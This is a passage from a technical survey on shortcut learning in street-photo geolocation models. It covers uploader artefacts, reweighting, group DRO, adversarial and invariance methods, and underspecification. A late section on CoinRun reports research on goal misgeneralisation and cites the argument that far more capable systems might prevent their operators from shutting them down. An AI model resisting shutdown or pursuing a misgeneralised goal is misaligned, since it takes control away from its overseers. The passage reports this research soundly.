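*k* / (70,000 + *k*) = 0.03,

so *k* is about 2,165. If B's share stays at 1% and both countries still count equally, the accuracy of the bonnet-only rule is

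0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 51%.

Its advantage over a coin toss has fallen from 14.5 percentage points to 1, so learning to use the bonnet now improves the model's accuracy much less. The bonnet is still strong evidence in the few photos that show it. Such a photo has a 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75% probability of coming from A, compared with 97% before the cap.

The cap deletes 27,835 photos, or 28% of A's collection. Developers can lose much less of the scenery if they choose the remaining photos well. If the driver took one photo every 100 metres, the 30,000 photos cover 3,000 km of road. Keeping one every 1.4 km leaves about as many photos as the cap allows and still represents the whole route.

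OpenStreetView-5M limits the number of images per place but not per uploader, so the driver with the red car could still supply images for 30,000 of its 100-metre squares. The dataset also favours sparsely covered areas, which may increase the share of images from places with only one or two active uploaders.

Contributions to Mapillary are very uneven. Neuhold and colleagues found that the people whose images they used had each uploaded from about 30 to 10 million images in total, most often around 35,000. A per-account cap in the low thousands could therefore affect many accounts, but it would not work as intended on someone who uploads under several names.

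### Weighting by uploader

Developers can keep all the photos and give each one a weight of one over its uploader's number of photos:

average loss = (1/*U*) × Σ loss(photo *i*) / *n*(*i*),

where *U* is the number of uploaders and *n*(*i*) is the number of photos from the person who uploaded photo *i*. Each uploader then has the same total influence. If A's other 70,000 photos come from 70 people with 1,000 each, the red car's share of A's total weight falls from 30% to 1/71, or 1.4%.

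The disadvantage is that a person's only photo counts as much as all 30,000 from the driver, even if it is blurred or has the wrong coordinates. Dividing by the square root of the number of photos is a compromise that would give the driver about 7% of A's weight.

Weighting the photos may also have little effect if the network is large enough to memorise them, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with rare groups. Plumb and colleagues cite several studies in which resampling or reweighting was less effective than editing the training photos or adding losses, though they did not include resampling or reweighting in their own comparison. An advantage of a cap is that the network can't memorise the photos left out.

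### Finding more uploaders

Caps and weights reduce each uploader's influence, but they don't remove the link between uploader and place. If the 71 people who photographed A never left the country, a model that recognised all 71 cars would still correctly locate every photo from A after the cap.

The problem is worst in sparse regions. If the driver with the red car is the only person who photographed a remote district, the bonnet appears in every photo of the district, whether the dataset keeps 30,000 of them or 2,165. A strict cap there reduces coverage, and the bonnet remains just as reliable a sign of the district.

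New uploaders can change this. If ten more people drive the same roads and each contribute as many photos as the first uploader, the red bonnet's share of the district's photos falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and the same utility poles and road markings appear behind eleven different bonnets. Adding uploaders also preserves regional evidence in the vehicles, because a type of car that is common in the district will appear among the new uploaders' cars too.

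Recruiting is inefficient if the aim is only to dilute one person's photos. To reduce the driver's 30,000 photos to 3% of A without deleting any, the organisers would have to add 900,000 new photos, bringing the collection to 1 million. A cap combined with a few new uploaders in the sparsest districts would need far fewer. The organisers should also avoid giving each region its own type of camera, as happened when Amsterdam divided its streets among three companies.

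## Training or correcting a model with uploader labels

Caps and weights change how much each uploader contributes to training, but the model can still lower its loss by using any cue that predicts location. Developers who know who uploaded each photo can also change the objective so that relying on the uploader raises the loss. OpenStreetView-5M includes the uploader of every image. The methods come from research on other kinds of groups, such as hospitals and camera-trap sites, where knowing the group is rarely enough to predict the answer. Several of them need changing when knowing the uploader is enough to predict the region, as it often is.

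### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss = maximum over groups *g* of (average loss on the photos in *g*).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed the groups from combinations of the answer and the suspected cue. For the red bonnet, the four groups are photos from country A and country B, each with and without the bonnet. A model that combines the bonnet with the scenery will tend to do worst on photos from B that show the bonnet. Those photos make up only 0.5% of the collection, so they hardly affect the average loss, but they would determine the worst-group loss.

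The training procedure keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a photo and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of the photo's group by exp(step size × loss), then rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the photo, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 2 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the group with the higher loss has 82% of the weight after ten photos from each. The model needs no group labels after training.

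Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training photos, because every group's training loss then falls to zero. On the CelebA portraits, group DRO with the usual settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty.

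Small groups remain a problem. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data had 56 photos, and a collection with 5,000 photos each from A and B would have 50 photos from B with the red bonnet. Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant, to give small groups more weight in training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. When the researchers tuned both the full method and a simpler one that samples every group equally often, the simpler method did nearly as well, reaching 88.0% against 91.4%.

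Group DRO would not work with each uploader as a group. If every uploader stays in one country, a model that recognises all their cars has a low loss on every uploader's photos, and so a low worst-group loss. Group DRO would also concentrate on the uploader with the hardest photos, which may be hard only because the uploader recorded the wrong coordinates. It can discourage a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the photos in at least one group.

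### Training against an uploader classifier

Adversarial training tries to remove the uploader from the features themselves. It attaches two heads to the image encoder, one that predicts the location and one that predicts the uploader. The uploader classifier learns to lower its own loss, while the encoder and the location head minimise

location loss − *λ* × uploader loss,

where *λ* sets how strongly the encoder works against the classifier. Each training step updates the classifier, then updates the encoder so that the location becomes easier to predict and the uploader harder. The linear layer that removed camera traces from finished encoders used the same principle.

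For uploaders who each work in one region, complete success would ruin the model. Let *U* be the uploader, *R* the region and *Z* the encoder's features. The probability of a region is the sum of the probabilities of its uploaders:

P(*R* = *r* | *Z*) = Σ P(*U* = *u* | *Z*), over the uploaders *u* who work in *r*.

If the features contain no information about the uploader, each P(*U* = *u* | *Z*) equals P(*U* = *u*), the uploader's share of the collection. The sum is then P(*R* = *r*), the region's share. The features therefore do not change any region's probability, and the model can do no better than always predict the most common region.

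Uploaders who travel relax this limit only slightly. Suppose two countries are equally common, half of the uploaders are based in each, and everyone takes 5% of their photos in the other country. Features that are independent of the uploader can then carry at most 0.29 bits of information about the country, but identifying the country takes 1 bit.

### Applying the constraint within each region

When the uploader determines the region, information theory splits what the features reveal into two parts:

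information about the uploader = information about the region + information about the uploader among those in the same region.

A model's features can identify an uploader partly because they reveal the region, which the model should learn, and partly because they reveal details specific to that person, such as the car bonnet in the frame. An ordinary adversary penalises both kinds of information. Giving the uploader classifier the true region as an extra input, or training a separate classifier for each region, limits the penalty to the person-specific details.

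This still permits the model to learn the region perfectly. Suppose two people upload from A and two from B, with equal numbers of photos. The table shows the best possible accuracy for three kinds of features:

| What the features contain | Predicting the country | Predicting the uploader | Predicting the uploader when told the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| The country only | 100% | 50% | 50% |
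| The uploader | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training against an ordinary adversary favours empty features, because they reduce the uploader classifier's accuracy to 25%. If the classifier is instead given the country, features that contain only the country don't improve its accuracy, so the adversarial term doesn't penalise them, and the location loss then favours them over empty ones. An uploader accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't indicate failure here, since guessing between a known country's two uploaders is right half the time.

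If the regions are too large, training would suppress features that are useful for geolocation. In a region covering all of Kenya, for example, a feature that separates Nairobi from Mombasa also helps to tell a Nairobi driver from a Mombasa driver. Smaller regions avoid this problem but are less likely to have several uploaders, and the constraint has no effect in a region with only one.

The constraint also removes some legitimate evidence. A type of car that is more common in A than in B is a real clue to the country, but within A it also helps identify the uploader, so the penalty applies to it. Conversely, the penalty doesn't apply to an artefact that all of a region's uploaders share, such as a camera that an organiser gave to everyone there.

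### Penalising predictors that differ across uploaders

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to differ between groups but requires the same final classifier to be the best one for every group. A common version minimises

average loss + *λ* × Σ (slope of group *g*'s loss)²,

where the slope measures how the group's loss would change if all the model's scores were slightly larger. A slope of zero means that the group's own data give no reason to trust the features more or less than the model already does.

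This penalty has the same weakness as group DRO when each uploader is a group. The Kenyan driver's photos all have the same answer, so a model that recognises the bonnet and is nearly certain of Kenya has almost no loss on them, and the slope of that loss is also close to zero. It would make more sense to divide the uploaders into several sets that each cover all the countries. The red bonnet then indicates Kenya only in the set that includes its driver, so a model that relies on it can't be optimal in every set.

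CORAL, another method of this type, penalises differences between groups in the averages and covariances of their features. If it compared uploaders across all regions, it would push photos from Kenya and Norway towards the same average features. It therefore has to compare uploaders within the same region, as with the adversary.

A large network could satisfy even correctly designed constraints by memorising which country each familiar car belongs to and passing only the country to its final features. On the training data, these features would look the same as if the network had recognised the scenery. They would contain nothing about the uploader beyond the country, and they would work equally well in every set of uploaders. The network would still fail on an unfamiliar car, so only a test on new uploaders can reveal the problem.

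### Results on new sites, hospitals and reviewers

The creators of *WILDS*, the benchmark collection with the 323 camera traps, tested three of these methods on groups that were absent from training. Besides the camera traps, the collection has tissue images from hospitals and product reviews from Amazon. The reviews are text, but they are the closest match to uploaders, because the models train on reviews by 5,008 people and have to predict star ratings for new reviewers. The table gives the macro F1 score for the camera traps, the accuracy for the hospitals, and the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile:

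| Method | New camera sites | New hospital | New reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 70.3 | 53.8 |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 59.5 | 52.9 |
| IRM | 15.1 | 64.2 | 52.4 |
| Group DRO | 23.9 | 68.4 | 53.3 |

CORAL's gain on the camera traps is the only improvement in the table. It recovers less than 2 of the 16 points that ordinary training loses between familiar and new sites, while IRM halved the score.

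Group DRO did help in one *WILDS* test, which involved detecting toxicity in comments that mention different demographic groups. Its accuracy on the worst group was 70.0%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. But all of those groups were in the training data, and the test was difficult because some were rare. This suggests that group DRO could help a geolocation model with the rare photos from B that show the red bonnet, but it gives little reason to expect better results on uploaders the model has never seen.

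Older tests of adversarial training were no more encouraging. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists results on DomainNet, where models have to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches. Ordinary training scored 40.9%, while adversarial training scored 38.3% whether or not the adversary took the class into account. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints figures from a 2021 comparison on PACS, a smaller benchmark of the same type. There, ordinary training scored 85.5%, and adversarial training scored 83.7% with an ordinary adversary and 82.6% with a class-aware one. Both benchmarks have every class in every style, so an image's group, here its style, doesn't determine the answer. They therefore can't show how much a within-region constraint would help when the group does determine it.

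*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits that 2021 comparison with showing that carefully tuned ordinary training matches or beats the prominent alternatives. More recent results on camera traps mostly fit this. In *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), ordinary training was right for 42.3% of photos from new sites in the *WILDS* data. EQRM, which is similar to group DRO but concentrates on the harder sites instead of the single worst one, was right for 40.8%. Scores varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs, which is too much to tell the two methods apart.

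*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ordinary training and IB-ERM, which restricts how much information the features carry, on a smaller camera-trap benchmark with four sites. The published scores were 46.1% for ordinary training and 56.4% for IB-ERM, but the rerun produced 49.0% and 50.3%. IB-ERM's lead fell from 10 points to just over 1, partly because the baseline scored higher in the rerun.

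Using group labels seems to help less with larger pretrained encoders. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) told the model which group each image came from, rather than hiding it. On PACS, this improved accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small DINOv2 encoder, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. Forcing a large pretrained encoder to ignore groups may even do harm, since *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that a model like CLIP could forget useful features it learned from varied data.

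None of these comparisons used photo uploaders as groups. Jiang and colleagues' new-uploader split of OpenStreetView-5M would allow a direct test. The baseline should be a plain model with well-chosen settings.

### Correcting a model after training

Retraining a whole geolocation model takes a lot of compute and may be unnecessary. The encoder may already represent the scenery well enough, and the last layer may give too much weight to the bonnet. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes the encoder and fits a new last layer on a small set of photos in which the artefact and the answer are unrelated. For example, the set could contain 50 photos from each combination of country (A or B) and bonnet (visible or not), so that the bonnet is equally common in both countries. The bonnet is then right half of the time, so in the logistic model with two cues it should contribute ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to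 the score.

Developers can't balance individual uploaders this way if each one stays in one country. They could instead fit the last layer on photos by uploaders the encoder has never seen. Features that recognise cars from the encoder's training photos would be useless because those cars wouldn't appear. The last layer could still learn the new uploaders' cars, so the photos would need to come from many uploaders.

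Another correction erases a direction from the features, using the same projection that tests whether a model relies on a probe's information. Again, the direction may encode the region as well as the uploader. Suppose the average features of the Kenyan driver's photos are *k* + *b*, where *k* comes from Kenya and *b* from the bonnet, and the average for photos from elsewhere is *o*. The difference is (*k* − *o*) + *b*, so erasing its direction would remove part of what distinguishes Kenya. If developers instead compare the driver with other uploaders in Kenya, whose average is *k*, the difference is just *b*, provided they all photograph similar places. The network may also store information about the bonnet in a form that no single direction captures.

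*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods using little data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation images. Group DRO and DFR generally did worse than the three methods based on explanations. One of those three projects out the artefact's direction, and another penalises the model's sensitivity to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, was the most consistent. It changes images just enough to flip the model's answer, then adds the altered copies to the training data. The comparison may understate what group DRO can do, because the researchers applied it to a finished model, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

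All the methods except counterfactual distillation needed group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried getting these labels by clustering attribution maps, but the clustering worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. Choosing settings was also unreliable because the validation data contained so few exceptions to the shortcut. If only five validation photos from B show the red bonnet, one photo changes the accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points.

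### Penalising attention to a marked region

Developers who can mark the bonnet in each training photo could penalise the model for using it, like the attention penalty in the robot experiments. This is a form of explanation-guided learning, which uses marked regions to steer training. It assumes that changing the attribution map also changes what the model relies on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested that assumption.

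They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the ten types of clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image, and it matched the answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. The researchers knew exactly where the clothing was, so they could compare four additions to the loss:

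- **Sufficiency** is the ordinary classification loss on a copy that shows only the clothing.
- **Uncertainty** penalises confident answers on a copy with the clothing hidden. A circle covers the item, so its outline gives nothing away.
- **Invariance** penalises attribution outside the clothing.
- **Alignment** penalises any mismatch between the attribution map and the clothing's outline, measured as 1 − their cosine similarity.

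Invariance and alignment increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency improved the attribution maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The researchers used accuracy on these same images to choose the weight of each addition, so all the gains are probably slightly overestimated.

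Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted the networks towards the clothing most reliably, mainly for the corner square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the answer. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects. Explanations that looked better therefore did not reliably mean that a network's behaviour had changed.

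The clearest example is a network that the researchers trained with all four additions and the strongest corner-square shortcut. Its accuracy improved, it relied more on the clothing, and its explanation maps highlighted the clothing much more. However, the maps became worse at predicting which pixels would change the network's answer. They think training increased the maps' emphasis on the clothing more than it increased the network's reliance on it.

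The robot experiments by Sun and colleagues had a better result. In scenes with distracting objects, the overlap between a model's attention and the regions a person had marked rose from 0.16 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the robot also succeeded more often. But those objects, unlike a familiar car bonnet, had not appeared in training.

For a geolocation model, the equivalent of sufficiency would be to add to the training set a copy of every photo without its bottom quarter. This would do little about camera traces, which resemble the colour cast. Sufficiency helped least consistently with the colour cast because no crop or mask can separate it from the object.

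### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Using labels for one artefact to correct a model can make it rely more on another artefact that isn't labelled. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset of images that each show a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, so a hatchback usually appears in a setting such as an alley, beside an object such as a fire hydrant.

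The table shows how many percentage points a network's accuracy drops, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix of images, when the background, the object or both are of the wrong type:

| Method | Labels used | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
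| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

With background labels alone, group DRO made the network rely much less on the background but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by a wrong object. With labels for both cues, it reduced both drops. Retraining the last layer had smaller effects, both good and bad.

Guessing the missing labels didn't solve the problem. Some methods do this by training a network briefly and treating its mistakes as the rare group. Li and colleagues found that a network relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, and relied more on the object after two. A method that used the mistakes from the first pass reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object. Using the mistakes from the second pass had the opposite effect.

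The same paper reports a similar pattern with what is probably an uploader artefact. Many ImageNet photos of cartons have a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. Adding a similar watermark to other photos reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training against a different shortcut, the texture of objects, increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points. This is weak evidence because the class has only 50 test photos, so the 6-point increase amounts to three photos.

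By contrast, suppressing one trace also weakened others in the camera-trace experiments by Stojnić and colleagues. Compression, resizing and camera traces may share low-level features, while a background and a fire hydrant have little in common.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains mathematically how one fix can make another shortcut more harmful. In a linear model with independent cues, the prediction for a photo depends on

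margin = strength of the scenery + strength of the cues that point to the right answer − strength of the cues that point to a wrong one,

and the answer is right if the margin is positive. Suppose the scenery has a strength of 2, the bonnet 1.5 and a camera trace 3. If the bonnet points to the right country and the trace to the wrong one, the margin is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is right. Removing the bonnet lowers the margin to −1, so the model is now wrong. It didn't start to give the trace more weight. It lost a cue that happened to be cancelling the trace out.

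The margin on photos where both cues mislead rises from −2.5 to −1, but the model still gets them wrong. Alavi proved that removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, even when it hurts some groups. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this, since group DRO with background labels reduced the drop for images with both cues wrong. The order of removal also matters, because removing only the camera trace would leave a margin of at least 0.5 on every photo. The model would then get every photo right while still using the bonnet.

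In simulations with linear models, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. But when the shortcut was removed from only half of the training examples, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, so the effect could be milder in a real collection where some bonnets remain visible.

Uploader labels have an advantage over labels for a particular artefact. If only the red bonnet is labelled, the model can still recognise the driver by the camera. An uploader label covers the bonnet, the camera and the mounting height, so a constraint within each region discourages the model from using any of them.

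## When artefact and location never come apart in the data

Uploader labels are of no use where a region has only one uploader and that person photographs nowhere else. Suppose the driver with the red bonnet took all 10,000 photos of a remote district and none outside it. Other people took 10,000 photos of the rest of the country, and none of these shows a red bonnet. A model has to decide whether a photo comes from the district. The table lists four rules it could learn, and whether each is right for every combination of place and bonnet:

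| Answer "district" if the photo shows | District, bonnet (10,000 photos) | Elsewhere, no bonnet (10,000 photos) | District, no bonnet (no photos) | Elsewhere, bonnet (no photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bonnet | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The district's scenery | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Both | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Either | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

All four rules fit the training photos perfectly, so every photo's loss is already zero. Reweighting only multiplies these losses, so no set of weights favours the scenery. Group DRO would have to put weight on the last two columns, which are empty. Caps and constraints within the region can't separate the rules either.

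### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. If that score is the only criterion, the choice among them is arbitrary. The researchers retrained models for images, medical scans, text and health records, changing only details such as the random seed. The retrained models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently in stress tests, which use inputs designed to check for a particular weakness.

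They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model on the training data has to use the unintended cue. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photo doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse. Flickr photos of dinner plates pose a structural problem too, because recognising the uploader is often the only way to locate them. In a district with unmistakable scenery and a single driver, the problem is only underspecified. The intended rule scores as well as any other there, but the data contain no photos on which the rules would give different answers.

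Developers could look for underspecification by training ten copies of a geolocation model with different seeds, then pasting the red bonnet into photos from elsewhere. If some copies change their prediction to the district and others don't, the training data didn't determine which cue the model would learn. If all ten change, the cause could be a structural problem, but it could also be simplicity bias leading every copy to learn the same easy cue.

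### Trips and visitors

Scenery rarely identifies a location perfectly, so suppose a rule based on scenery alone is right for 95% of photos, whichever car is in view. The driver then uploads 100 photos from a trip elsewhere, taken on roads that other people have also covered. The bonnet rule is wrong about all 100, while the scenery rule is wrong about 5% of all 20,100 photos, or 1,005. The bonnet rule still makes fewer errors, and would continue to do so until the driver had uploaded about 1,050 photos from trips.

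Giving equal weight to every combination of place and bonnet in the data makes the 100 photos count for much more. The table shows each rule's weighted accuracy in per cent. "Visitor" means 100 photos of the district by someone whose car also appears in photos of many other places.

| Rule | Original photos | With the trip | With the visitor | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnet | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50 |
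| Scenery | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Both cues required | 97.5 | 96.7 | 65 | 72.5 |
| Either cue enough | 97.5 | 65 | 96.7 | 72.5 |

The trip's photos count heavily against the bonnet rule, but the rule that requires both cues still beats the scenery rule, and it would miss every stranger's photo of the district. With the visitor's photos instead of the trip's, the best rule accepts either cue. That rule does less harm, because the bonnet causes errors only when a red one appears in a photo taken elsewhere. For a model that has to locate strangers' photos, a visitor's photos of the district are therefore more useful than photos from a trip by its only driver.

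The visitor's photos from elsewhere matter. A second resident with a blue car would disprove the red-bonnet rule, but the model could learn to associate both cars with the area. Trips have a similar limit. If the driver's other photos all show a desert that nobody else has covered, the model needs to learn only enough scenery to tell the driver's two areas apart. A large network may also memorise the trip.

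Developers could fill both empty columns without taking new photos by removing the bonnet from photos of the district and pasting it into photos from elsewhere. Each edited copy keeps its original's location label, so the labels reflect the developers' judgement that the bonnet is not evidence of location.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) work out how much data a linear model needs to learn the intended rule when the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals. If the unintended cues have the same link to the answer in every environment, no amount of data identifies the intended rule. Otherwise, under further conditions, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the link varies. Halving γ quadruples the data required, so a few very different environments can be more useful than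 many similar ones.

The variation also has to cover every unintended cue. If the driver buys a blue car but keeps the same camera, then takes the old red car on trips with a borrowed camera, the bonnet no longer identifies the district but the camera trace still does. Even sufficient variation may be hard to use. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an exhaustive search through possible rules needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best method fast enough to be practical.

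### Learning several rules and choosing one

Photos by new uploaders can help even without location labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that uses such unlabelled photos. In the paper's example, every cow in the dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis tries to learn both rules. One labelled photo of a cow in the desert then shows which rule is right.

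In the first stage, several heads share an image encoder, and training minimises

classification loss of the heads on labelled photos + *λ*₁ × mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled photos + *λ*₂ × difference between each head's mix of answers on unlabelled photos and the expected mix.

The mutual information is zero when knowing one head's answers doesn't help predict another's. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over a reward for disagreement because two heads can disagree on every photo by using the same cue and giving opposite answers. The last term stops a head from giving the same answer for every photo.

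In the second stage, developers choose a head. They can label the photos on which the heads disagree most, label a random sample, or use attribution maps to see which head responds to the intended part of the image. For a random sample, Lee and colleagues proved that

number of labels = 2 × ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *Δ*²

is enough to pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *Δ* is the difference in error rate between the best two. With two heads, a difference of 0.3 and *δ* = 0.05, that comes to 98 labels. The proof assumes independent photos, so in geolocation they should come from about 98 different people. Labelling the disagreements is much cheaper, and in one experiment a single label was enough.

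The researchers tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled photo shows a bird on its usual background, while the unlabelled photos include all four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst group was 7.0% for ordinary training, 47.1% for group DRO and 82.4% for DivDis. Training two separate networks and choosing the better one reached only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. The test most similar to handling photos from a new uploader used tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. DivDis scored 90.4% on it, and the next-best method that used unlabelled images scored 86.7%.

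Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that these results depend heavily on the unlabelled photos. DivDis worked best when the unintended cue was right for half of those photos. As that share approached 100%, accuracy fell to chance, because photos on which two rules agree can't be used to tell the rules apart. D-BAT, a related method that does train for disagreement on every photo, worked best when the cue was always wrong. Accuracy dropped by as much as 30 percentage points away from the best setting.

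If none of the photos from new uploaders shows a red bonnet, two heads that both rely on the bonnet will predict "elsewhere" every time. Their mutual information is then zero, the best possible value, so only the last term of the loss pushes them towards another cue. Lee and colleagues treat that term as optional, but it would be essential here and would require a reasonable estimate of how many of the new photos come from the district.

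Adding more heads does not reliably help. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from using more than two. They also proved that, for tasks with two possible answers, a set of heads nearly twice as large as the number of test photos can meet the diversity requirement without any head beating chance. Lee and colleagues found that two heads were too few for images with four cues, but even with four heads, the best accuracy on the hardest cue was 53.4%, compared with 50% for chance and an upper bound of 68.7%. The scenery may well be the hardest cue in a street-level photo.

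More recent work applies the same idea to models that adjust themselves to unlabelled photos while in use. These methods usually change the model to make its answers more confident, and many different changes achieve this equally well. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method on blurred photos with five random seeds. Confidence was almost identical across the runs, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Keeping several deliberately different versions and combining their answers gained 1 to 4 points over existing methods. Combining answers requires no labels, but it lets the other rules influence every prediction alongside the intended one.

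### The coin at the end of the level

Agents, which learn to choose actions, can face the same ambiguity. In CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right. Only collecting the coin earns a reward, so going right and going for the coin earn the same reward on every level, just as the bonnet and the scenery predict the same district.

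Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

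Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the agents kept using its usual location as a guide until that region was quite large.

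As in geolocation, two rules work equally well on the training examples, and a few exceptions can separate them. The analogy is weaker for what the system does after training. A geolocation model that relies on the bonnet outputs one wrong location, whereas an agent with the wrong goal takes a long series of actions, and its skill at avoiding obstacles helps it reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that this could become dangerous in far more capable systems, which might, for example, prevent their operators from shutting them down.

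Calling something a goal also requires more evidence than calling it a cue. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, the agent's path has to be more probable for a system that pursues some reward than for one that merely follows a fixed policy. A swap test is enough to show that a classifier relies on a bonnet.

An agent may not have one consistent goal. The CoinRun agents consist of an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic had learned to value the end wall, and gave the highest values to positions next to it whether or not a coin was there. The actor had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, it carried on through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

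### Extending a goal to new situations

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, approaches the problem through concept extrapolation, which he defines in his series of posts *Concept Extrapolation* as taking a concept or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. He considers such extrapolation unavoidable because training data are never complete.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent built on this idea, called ACE:

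1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explores 50 levels with coins in random places, without receiving any reward.
3. An algorithm compares the two sets of images and produces two guesses about what earned the reward: reaching the end or getting the coin.
4. A person looks at a typical image for each guess and picks the coin.
5. The agent practises on the new levels, using the chosen guess as its reward.

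ACE got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a program that always moved right. A "prudent" version of ACE, which pursued the average of the two guesses without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. The researchers describe the CoinRun challenge as solved, but ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of those misses may reflect a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it produces its guesses.

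The prudent version doesn't carry over well to geolocation. An agent can often satisfy both guesses by collecting the coin and then going to the end. A photo has only one location, so a model with two candidate rules can at best report both answers and let the user decide.

### Whether pretraining can supply the intended rule

A network doesn't learn one of several equally good rules at random, and broad pretraining might make it usually learn the intended one. An encoder pretrained on web images has processed red cars from many countries, so its earlier training doesn't tie them to one district. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar idea to detect shortcuts in language models. It assumes that a spurious cue was unrelated to the task in the pretraining data, so the new link between them is unexpected and produces an unusually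 large training signal. A test like this might flag the red bonnet, but if the pretraining data had no photos of the district, the link between the district's scenery and its location would be just as unexpected.

Benoit and colleagues' results show that pretraining can help but is unreliable. Diversification worked well only with a suitable network, and the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No combination was best on both of their main datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which would work. In geolocation, pretraining has not been enough so far. Nearest-neighbour search with StreetCLIP, which has broad pretraining, lost 27 points of country accuracy when Jiang and colleagues tested it on new uploaders.

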